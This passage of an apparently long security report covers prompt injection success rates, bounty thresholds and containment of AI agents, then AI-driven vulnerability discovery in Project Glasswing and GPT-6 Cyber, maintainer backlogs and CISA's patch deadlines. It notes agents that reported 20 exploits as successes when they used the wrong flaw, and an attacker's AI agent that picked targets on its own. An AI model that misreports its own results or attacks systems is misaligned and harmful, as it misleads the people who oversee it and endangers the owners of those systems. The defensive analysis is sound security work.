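| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% | About 300,000 |

If a filter stops 90% of the successful attacks but 1% of attempts still succeed, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one leak. A tester who tries the attack 100 times therefore has a 37% chance of seeing every try fail and closing the ticket while the flaw remains.

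The assumption of independence matters a lot. If one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never do, an attacker who sends a single wording 1,000 times will probably get nothing, while one who has found the right wording will succeed every time. Repeating the original message is therefore a weak test of a fix. Testers need many different wordings, including new ones from people who know how the fix works, and they need to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

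Failed attempts also help the defender. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their messages before one works. In this example, a company that notices the attack within the first 50 messages has a 61% chance of having lost nothing.

### What developers pay researchers to report

Organisations that run bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, must decide how reliably an attack has to work to qualify. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts prompt injections that make a user's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if they work at least 50% of the time.

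The threshold makes reports easy to check. An attack that works half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row, whereas confirming one that works 1% of the time can take hundreds of tries. But the attack in the example would be expected to leak data ten times, even though it falls far below the threshold. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. For attacks that are easy to repeat, a better threshold would be the expected number of successes over a realistic number of attempts.

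The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. This gives researchers a clear pass or fail, but a prompt that gets nine answers could be nearly as worrying.

### Catalogue the flaw or contain it

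Many people in the field want CVEs assigned to the applications that use models, not to the models themselves. A CVE working group on AI, which had drafted a playbook by October 2025, told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications. NVIDIA goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that a CVE should identify a particular weakness that someone can fix, and that an entry for a model would usually just repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. It makes a possible exception for models deliberately corrupted through their training data.

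NVIDIA's rule works for EchoLeak, where Microsoft could change the application. It works less well when a new version of a model is, say, twice as easy to manipulate as the old one. Dozens of companies may have built products on that model, and each would have to discover the change for itself.

A separate register could record such changes. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already classifies failures of AI systems, and the security company Zafran complains in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems slows fixes. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, propose distinct but parallel processes for security flaws and safety hazards, because views of what counts as harmful output change over time and differ between societies. They also warn against running the two in isolation. The same prompt injection attack can expose personal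 data or produce toxic text, so it could fall under either process. A separate register would also be of little use to a security team whose scanners and deadlines depend on CVE identifiers.

David C prefers to treat the weakness as a permanent residual risk and limit the damage. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, and cites the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to internal files. Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

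Filters are still worth having, but they are a poor substitute. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares them to the firewalls that companies put in front of insecure websites. A small filtering model can miss disguised instructions that the main model can interpret, while a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

Containment is also much easier to verify. A tester can use the assistant's account to try to open a forbidden file or contact an outside address, and see whether the system blocks the attempt. If it does, the success rate of prompt injection matters far less, because even an assistant that follows the attacker's instructions every time can't get the data out.

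Keeping outside text apart makes an assistant less useful, and Reddy and Gujral accept that it may ignore relevant information. AI developers face a hard trade-off between security and usefulness with their own research agents, which may need to read public web pages, work on confidential code and use the network in the same task. They can split the work so that an agent without credentials reads the web and passes on only results in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. Some tasks can't be split this way, and David C advises that if the remaining risk to a system is unacceptable, it may not be a good use for a language model.

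## Project Glasswing: when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Microsoft took five months to fix a single flaw, EchoLeak. In 2026 AI models began to find thousands of flaws, and the people who check reports, write patches and install them could not keep up. Project Glasswing is the clearest example because Anthropic, which runs it, publishes running totals. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, so they could search their software for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

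Project Glasswing's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it did not release the model to the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it added about 150 organisations to the project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Most of the 10,000 remain secret until users have installed the patches, so outsiders can't check the total. Anthropic has published much more about its own search of open-source software, whose code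 anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. A candidate is only a crash or a hypothesis until someone confirms it. Six outside security firms do most of this work, reproducing each problem and judging its severity. Someone then has to check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the project's maintainers.

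Reviewers had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 by that date. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. Anthropic applied the second percentage to the whole group:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870, or "nearly 3,900" serious flaws

This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates were about as good as the reviewed ones. It also relies on the reviewers' severity ratings, and maintainers may rate the same flaws lower. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. If maintainers downgraded all the real flaws among the 6,202 in the same proportion, about 3,150 serious ones would remain.

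The totals for all severities show how far the findings had progressed. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
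| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Commentators were still quoting the 97 patches in mid-June, but the count dates from 22 May.

Anthropic describes human review as the limiting step, and 31,590 candidates were still awaiting review in November. But the maintainers also have a backlog. Between the two dates they received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and released about three patches a day, so the number of reported but unpatched findings grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

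The real backlog is smaller, because some unreviewed reports are false alarms and Anthropic can miss fixes that projects release without an advisory. Anthropic also noted in May that most reports were only weeks old. This was still partly true in November, because it had sent many of them in the autumn.

### How many of the findings hold up

Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked the totals against Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In November he counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 7,349 entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He therefore questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are true positives.

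The definition of a true positive explains part of the discrepancy. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a true positive can be a duplicate or a real bug that the maintainer decides not to fix. The 94.2% therefore measures how often reported bugs are real, and is a poor guide to how many new flaws need fixing. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

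The ledger also listed only 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard listed 629. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the ledger identifies a flaw only after its disclosure period ends. Until then, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so outsiders can check later that it has not altered them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June of "something fishy about the data" and of Anthropic's refusal to release details.

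Results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were worse than the averages. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Curl is only one project, and researchers have already searched it heavily, so other projects may well get more from the reports. Still, a maintainer's verdict is more useful than a reviewer's, because the maintainer knows which inputs the code is meant to withstand and decides what to fix.

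### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The company rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. In October its researchers had tried the model on the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system used on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers.

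Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the search. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the total. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours.

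The last group wrote exploits that give an ordinary user "root" access, meaning full control of the machine. OpenAI counted 948 flaws with a working exploit, after merging exploits that used the same flaw. It put the cost of model use at $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw, which leaves out the time researchers spent reviewing the results. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind.

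OpenAI said that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By the end of the ten-day project, Linux developers had patched 61 of the other 360, and the remaining 299 were under public discussion. Other people had apparently found more than a third of the flaws at about the same time.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had already searched the browser with several generations of AI models, including Mythos Preview. A company that scans its code once with the best available model will need to scan it again when a better one appears. OpenAI now uses GPT-6 Cyber on its own systems too, including those it uses to train models.

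### Many more disclosures, somewhat more attacks

Google counted 5,045 newly published vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,413 in a single monthly release in October, more than in all of 2025. To exclude poor-quality entries, Epoch AI (2026) looked only at 21 major organisations, whose high and critical-severity flaws in June came to more than 3.5 times the record from before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly caused some of the increase, and that greater interest in bug-hunting may also have contributed.

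Attackers use very few of these flaws. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of those published in 2026. It recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher told Open Source Security (2026) that the company's figures for the first half of 2026 showed no such growth over the previous year.

The two counts cover different periods, and Google's includes August, when attackers used 22 zero-days, twice the monthly average for the year. Google warns that a single campaign can make such small numbers jump, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The evidence for a surge in disclosures is therefore much stronger than for a surge in attacks. A security team that ranks flaws by signs of real exploitation does not have twice as many emergencies when the number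 of published flaws doubles.

The increase includes flaws in software for running AI. Google tracked more than 1,500 such flaws that became public in 2026, half of them in frameworks that coordinate agents, such as Langflow. Another 212 were in programs that serve models to users. Nearly a quarter of these came from interfaces that require no login, as in Ray, or allowed an attacker to make a server send requests on their behalf. Such flaws can let an attacker extract model checkpoints. Google has so far confirmed attacks on only a handful of the flaws in AI software.

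### Triage when most reports are real

Maintainers used to complain mainly about worthless reports. Stenberg stopped paying for reports to curl in January 2026 because so many were AI-written junk. That spring the reports got better but the workload grew, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). The team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

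A maintainer can often reject a bad report quickly, but a good one needs a patch, tests and a new release. More accurate models can therefore make more work for maintainers, at least until there are no more flaws for the models to find. Many projects have hardly anyone to do this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers.

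Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, while others have asked for all its findings without waiting for review. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that projects can request, but they must sort the results themselves. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the work to the maintainers, which Garrity criticises. The criticism is fair for a project with one tired volunteer, but a well-staffed team may prefer to see everything early.

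Sending a patch with the report helps more. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint effort with OpenAI in which engineers check findings, write fixes and add tests. By 22 June, maintainers had accepted 37 of their patches. The Atlantic Council notes that seven funders, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed $12.5 million in March to help maintainers deal with reports. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a central clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which could spare maintainers some duplicate reports.

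Large projects may be able to catch up with reported flaws. Torvalds wrote on 8 November that kernel fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

### The 90-day norm

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. The deadline pressures slow software makers, and the 45 days give users time to update.

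Large batches of reports make the deadline hard to meet. Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If one maintainer received ten of them on the same day and fixed them one after another, the last patch would come after 20 weeks, seven weeks past the deadline. Publishing the flaws at the deadline would then expose users to those that the maintainer could not reasonably have fixed in time.

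Longer deadlines also have a drawback, because secrecy protects less when other people with similar models are searching the same code. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, but an attacker who finds a flaw first won't tell the maintainer. No deadline helps with the thousands of candidates that Anthropic has not yet reviewed, since the maintainers don't know about them.

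Both companies sensibly send the most serious findings first. They could also keep the 90-day limit for flaws that an attacker could easily use and let maintainers negotiate longer for minor ones. Outsiders could judge such exceptions better if they had more data. The Atlantic Council wants AI developers to publish combined figures on the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and how quickly maintainers respond. These figures would not reveal any single vulnerability.

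### From a patch to an exploit

A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the code before and after it to find the flaw. Skilled people have long done this by hand, and AI makes it much faster. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits in hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

Google has found an attacker's server set up to do the same. According to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), the server's agents compared software before and after security updates, built exploits for the flaws they found and could launch those exploits automatically. Google also says AI may explain some of the growth in attacks on flaws that are already public.

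Organisations can have very little time to patch a flaw. An AI agent from Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication. Five more groups followed within a week. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, four days before the patch came out.

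Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). A company that slow would have been exposed to BeyondTrust's first attackers for about five weeks. Even RAND's seven-day deadline at SL3 would have been too long. The US government changed the patch deadlines for its own agencies in June 2026.

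### Patches written by AI

OpenAI calls automated patch writing "essential" now that flaws are being found so quickly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, to patch the Linux flaws, OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and told it to follow the style of nearby code, run automated checks and look for variants of the same mistake. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the maintainers.

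A bad patch can break a feature, add a new flaw, or block one exploit while leaving the underlying mistake in place. Human engineers at NVIDIA made that last error in their first fix for the Container Toolkit. Rerunning the exploit to test a patch can mislead, as OpenAI's work shows. In an early run, its agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root access through a different zero-day from the one assigned. An engineer who tested with one of those exploits could reject a sound patch, or approve one that stopped the exploit but left the assigned flaw open. OpenAI has since added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw.

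Good patches therefore need the project's existing tests, a new test for the flaw, a search for variants and a reviewer who knows the code. Such reviewers are scarce, and one with hundreds of plausible patches to approve will be tempted to skim. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that the tricky part is working with existing projects to get a fix accepted, because open source has always depended on trust between people.

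Companies that own their code avoid much of this. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software, so they didn't have to contact volunteers or coordinate disclosure. Its count doesn't show how many patches later needed repair.

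### Who gains

Software makers have some advantages over attackers. They can search code before releasing it, they know how it is supposed to work, and they can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Glasswing also gave them months of access to a model that the public could not use. Anthropic expects much safer software in the long run, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

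The benefit depends on how long the best models stay ahead of openly available ones. Hacktron found that the best models could adapt an exploit for the PHP flaw to a new target in hours, while the openly available models it tested failed. It expects that gap to narrow.

Users who patch slowly may end up worse off. Every fix in a new version of Firefox gives attackers a clue about how to break into the old one, so someone who never updates might have been safer if nobody had looked for the flaws. This is only true of flaws that attackers would not have found by themselves, and there are fewer of those as models get cheaper. Daniel Bechenea of the company Pentest-Tools says in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that software makers can ship more patches, but this doesn't make their customers install them any faster.

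Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure company Luta Security, says patching everything promptly is "not an achievable goal and it wasn't before all this" (Infosecurity Magazine, *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*, 2026). She tells companies to patch as fast as they can but to put most of their effort into reducing their attack surface, so that attackers can reach fewer of the remaining flaws. Google's figures support her view, since a company that tried to patch everything would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

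An AI developer can search its own code with the best models available, but it has to wait for other people to fix Linux and the packages on its clusters. OpenAI's researchers warn that an ordinary account on an out-of-date system should be treated as root access if the attacker is well resourced. Agents in test environments often have such accounts. The researchers recommend further isolation with tools such as Firecracker, which runs jobs in small virtual machines. However, Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker and a medium-severity one in runc, which starts containers, so updates to isolation tools should be near the top of the patching list.

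## The US directive of June 2026 on what to patch first

Software makers now publish more flaws than anyone can patch at once, and attackers use very few of them, so a company needs a rule for deciding which to fix first. The clearest public rule is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 10 June 2026. It sets a deadline for fixing each flaw based on the combination of answers to four questions about it. CISA wrote the directive for civilian government networks, and it suits some parts of an AI developer's network much better than others.

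### Four questions and sixteen combinations

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on these questions:

- Is the system publicly exposed? It is if untrusted people, or people who have not logged in, can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can attackers automate the attack? The answer is yes only if they can reliably automate every step from finding a target to running the exploit.
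- Does the attack give total or partial control? Disclosure of all the information on the system also counts as total.

CISA assesses every CVE for KEV status, automation and control, and publishes the results through services such as its Vulnrichment programme. An agency therefore only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. The deadlines below are from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

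| | Exposed, in KEV | Internal, in KEV | Exposed, not in KEV | Internal, not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and a search | 3 days and a search | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days and a search | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

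The search is a "forensic triage", a check for signs that someone has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system, which could be years away.

If total control counts as a yes, three or more yes answers always mean a three-day deadline. A KEV listing alone means a 14-day deadline. If the system is internal and the flaw is unlisted, the degree of control doesn't affect the deadline, so a flaw that gives an attacker total control of the machine can wait as long as one that leaks a little data.

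Some accounts of the directive differ from CERT/CC's table. Tenable, for example, writes that every listed flaw giving total control needs a fix and a search within three days. In the table, such a flaw has a 14-day deadline and needs no search if the system is internal and attackers can't automate the attack.

### Working some flaws through the table

Suppose a company runs vLLM, a program that serves language models, on an internet-facing inference server. CVE-2026-9540 lets a remote attacker disrupt the program without logging in. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack but would gain only partial control. CISA knew of exploit code but no attacks. Under the directive's deadlines, the company has 14 days to patch, or 60 if it moves the server onto a private network that only staff can reach.

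Another vLLM flaw lets a user crash the whole server by sending a specially made one-pixel image. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22773* reports CISA's assessment that attackers can't automate the attack and that it gives them partial control. The deadline is therefore 60 days for an exposed server and the next upgrade for an internal one. CVSS reverses the directive's ranking of the two flaws, scoring the crash 6.5 and the disruption 5.3. The directive's impact question mainly concerns control and disclosure, so downtime has little effect on the deadline. A company that sells access to its models could reasonably fix the crash sooner.

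The PHP flaws of October 2026 were much more urgent. They let attackers run code on a web server without logging in, and the patch came out on 21 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP* reports that CISA added them to KEV on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them and search for intruders. Before the listing, an agency would have had three days to patch a public web server if it thought attackers could automate the attack, and 14 days if it thought they couldn't. This was debatable, because the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target's PHP version and software. After the listing, the deadline was three days in either case.

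By contrast, the directive lets the fix for the 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit wait until the next major upgrade on an internal cluster. The flaw lets a container take over its host, but CISA lists it as having no known exploitation and not being automatable. Waiting for the upgrade is far too slow if AI agents on the cluster can build their own containers.

### Why some fixes come with a search

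A patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it. The attacker may have installed malware or copied passwords and session tokens. A session token proves to a system that a user has logged in, and it can keep working after the patch. The directive therefore requires a search when attackers are known to use the flaw, the flaw gives them total control, and either the system is exposed or attackers can automate the attack.

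CISA's guidance sets a timetable for the work, which Inside Privacy summarises in *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Within two hours of a KEV listing, an agency should work out whether the flaw requires a search and call in its response team. Within a day it should save evidence, starting with whatever is in memory, and only then patch, because a patch that restarts the machine erases the memory. It should spend the second day looking for stolen data and movement to other machines, and write a report by the end of the third.

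IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) criticises the directive for being vague about what counts as forensic triage. IANS expects most agencies to scan their logs for known signs of an attack. This is much better than nothing, but it will mostly find attackers who use methods that are already documented.

The search doesn't require evidence that an attack has succeeded. In *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026), a CISA spokesperson points to a rule that attempted exploitation is enough for a KEV listing. CrowdStrike had seen no successful attacks on the PHP flaws by 23 October. Counting attempts gets flaws into the catalogue sooner, but it also means that some searches find nothing.

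### Whom the directive binds, and when

The directive binds the civilian agencies of the US executive branch. It exempts national security systems and certain systems of the military and intelligence agencies. It covers systems that contractors or cloud providers run for an agency, but it binds a contractor directly only if its contract requires compliance. CISA has told agencies to review those contracts.

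The directive replaces a 2019 directive on internet-accessible systems and the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue. Under the 2021 directive, agencies had to report progress on listed flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Federal News Network puts the average federal deadline before 2026 at two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, said it had always been "a little mysterious" when a listed flaw got an unusually short deadline.

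CISA began using the shorter deadlines soon after it issued the directive. On 8 June, two days before the directive, it listed a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many language models, and gave agencies two weeks to fix it. On 7 July it listed a flaw in Langflow and gave them three days, as Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports. Agencies had 60 days to rewrite their procedures. From 7 December 2026 they must meet all the deadlines in the table, including those for unlisted flaws.

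Cloud providers face matching rules from FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, but moved the date to 7 December 2026 after CISA issued the directive. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and then loses it. FedRAMP also ruled that monthly scanning, which most services certified under its older rules relied on, was no longer enough. An AI developer that sells a certified cloud service to the government therefore has to meet these deadlines even though the directive doesn't bind it directly.

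Two of FedRAMP's rules differ usefully from CISA's. A provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. A provider also doesn't have to fix a flaw fully by the deadline if it mitigates the flaw until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet.

### How fast organisations patch

CISA argued for the directive using figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, gives the previous year's median as 32 days.

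These figures describe organisations in general, so they don't show how far federal agencies are from meeting the new deadlines. The median of 43 days also probably understates how long organisations take to fix flaws. If they never finished fixing about three-quarters of the flaws, the median presumably covers only the rest.

CISA argues that agencies can patch the worst flaws faster by putting off the rest. It tested the table on the vulnerabilities at one large, unnamed agency. Only 1% needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hoped that the directive would therefore create no extra work.

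One agency is a small sample, and its network may have had few systems facing the internet. The saving also depends heavily on the question about automation. The table allows a fix to wait for the next upgrade only if attackers can't automate the attack, so the answer must have been "no" for every flaw in that 60%. If an agency followed FedRAMP and assumed automation, all of those fixes would be due within 60 days. That assumption would shorten the deadline for six of the eight combinations for attacks that can't be automated.

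AI is making that assumption more realistic. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to choose and attack targets. When the model failed to exploit a flaw in Langflow, it looked for other flaws on its own. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, some by hand. CISA's answers on automation will go out of date if the agency bases them on what scripts could do before such agents existed.

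### Are three days realistic?

Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). IANS points out that they are shorter than those of most mature companies and are measured in calendar days. For example, Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) reports that on Friday 20 November CISA listed four flaws in products from VMware, Cisco, Apache and SAP, with fixes due on Monday.

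Butera said that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three. Attackers can move much faster. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that on the day the PHP patch came out, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Three days is too long to leave flaws like these unpatched on an exposed server that has no other protection. CISA advised anyone who could not patch immediately to take PHP systems offline.

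Installing patches quickly also has risks. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) warns companies not to install patches on important systems before testing them on less critical ones. It describes an outage on 12 and 13 November that affected about 80% of Microsoft 365 customers. A bug in a July update caused the outage, and it appeared only when the load was higher than in Microsoft's tests. A few more days of testing would probably not have caught the bug, so the outage is a better argument for being able to reverse an update quickly than for delaying it.

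Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. The directive's definition of remediation may partly fill this gap. According to *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA & Comply with CISA BOD* (2026) by Qualys, which sells remediation tools, the definition covers isolating the system, mitigating the flaw or uninstalling the software, as well as patching. Wiley Rein reads CISA's guidance as treating the patch as the default and expecting agencies to contact CISA if they have severe difficulty installing it. But Inside Privacy says that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. An AI developer in the middle of a training run could cut off internet access within three days and install the patch at the next planned stop.

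runZero's *From two weeks to three days* raises another objection, that very short deadlines may make KEV less useful as a signal of urgency. On an exposed system, a listed flaw gets more than three days only if attackers can't automate the attack and would gain only partial control. An agency with many exposed systems could therefore face three-day deadlines so often that they no longer convey urgency.

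One exception is a flaw in Outlook that Microsoft fixed in November. Of the more than 1,000 flaws fixed in that release, it was the only one attackers were known to be using. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) notes that it was also the only one Microsoft rated "Moderate", so a team that started with the 63 flaws rated critical would have reached it last. A victim has to open a file, and the attacker gets data that helps to impersonate that person. CISA gave agencies 14 days to fix the flaw, which fits the table if the attack can't be automated and gives partial control.

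### Less analysis from the National Vulnerability Database

As CISA asked agencies to be more selective, NIST was cutting back the information that many organisations use to decide what to patch first. NIST previously aimed to analyse every CVE in the NVD, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws listed in KEV, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software (The Hacker News, 2026). Critical software includes programs that run with high privileges or control access to data.

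NIST (2026) attributes the change to growth in submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. All other CVEs stay in the database, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and doesn't schedule them for analysis. It moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into the same category. Anyone can ask NIST by email to analyse a particular flaw, which it will do as resources allow.

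NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE has already provided one. A second score can be useful because a large disagreement gives a security team reason to assess the flaw itself. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25960* reports that GitHub's advisory gave one vLLM flaw a score of 5.4. The NVD's entry, as reproduced by Intruder, gives it 9.8. The higher score isn't necessarily right, but for a similar flaw published today, the team might see only the lower one.

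NIST is unlikely to analyse flaws in AI software that no federal agency uses, unless the software counts as critical. This probably affects small research tools, such as libraries for training or for examining a model's inner workings, more than well-known programs. The history in NIST's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) shows that NIST still analysed a vLLM flaw in June 2026, six days after receiving it. If a flaw in a less familiar library goes unanalysed, a scanner that depends on the NVD's product lists may not match it to the copy on a company's cluster. The company would then see no warning and could easily assume that its copy has no flaw.

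AI developers can make up for some of this. CISA's answers on automation and control cover every CVE, so developers can use the directive's table without an NVD score. They can also get affected versions from library maintainers' advisories. But a company needs an accurate inventory to use either source, and it has to check that its scanner uses sources other than the NVD.

### Flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them

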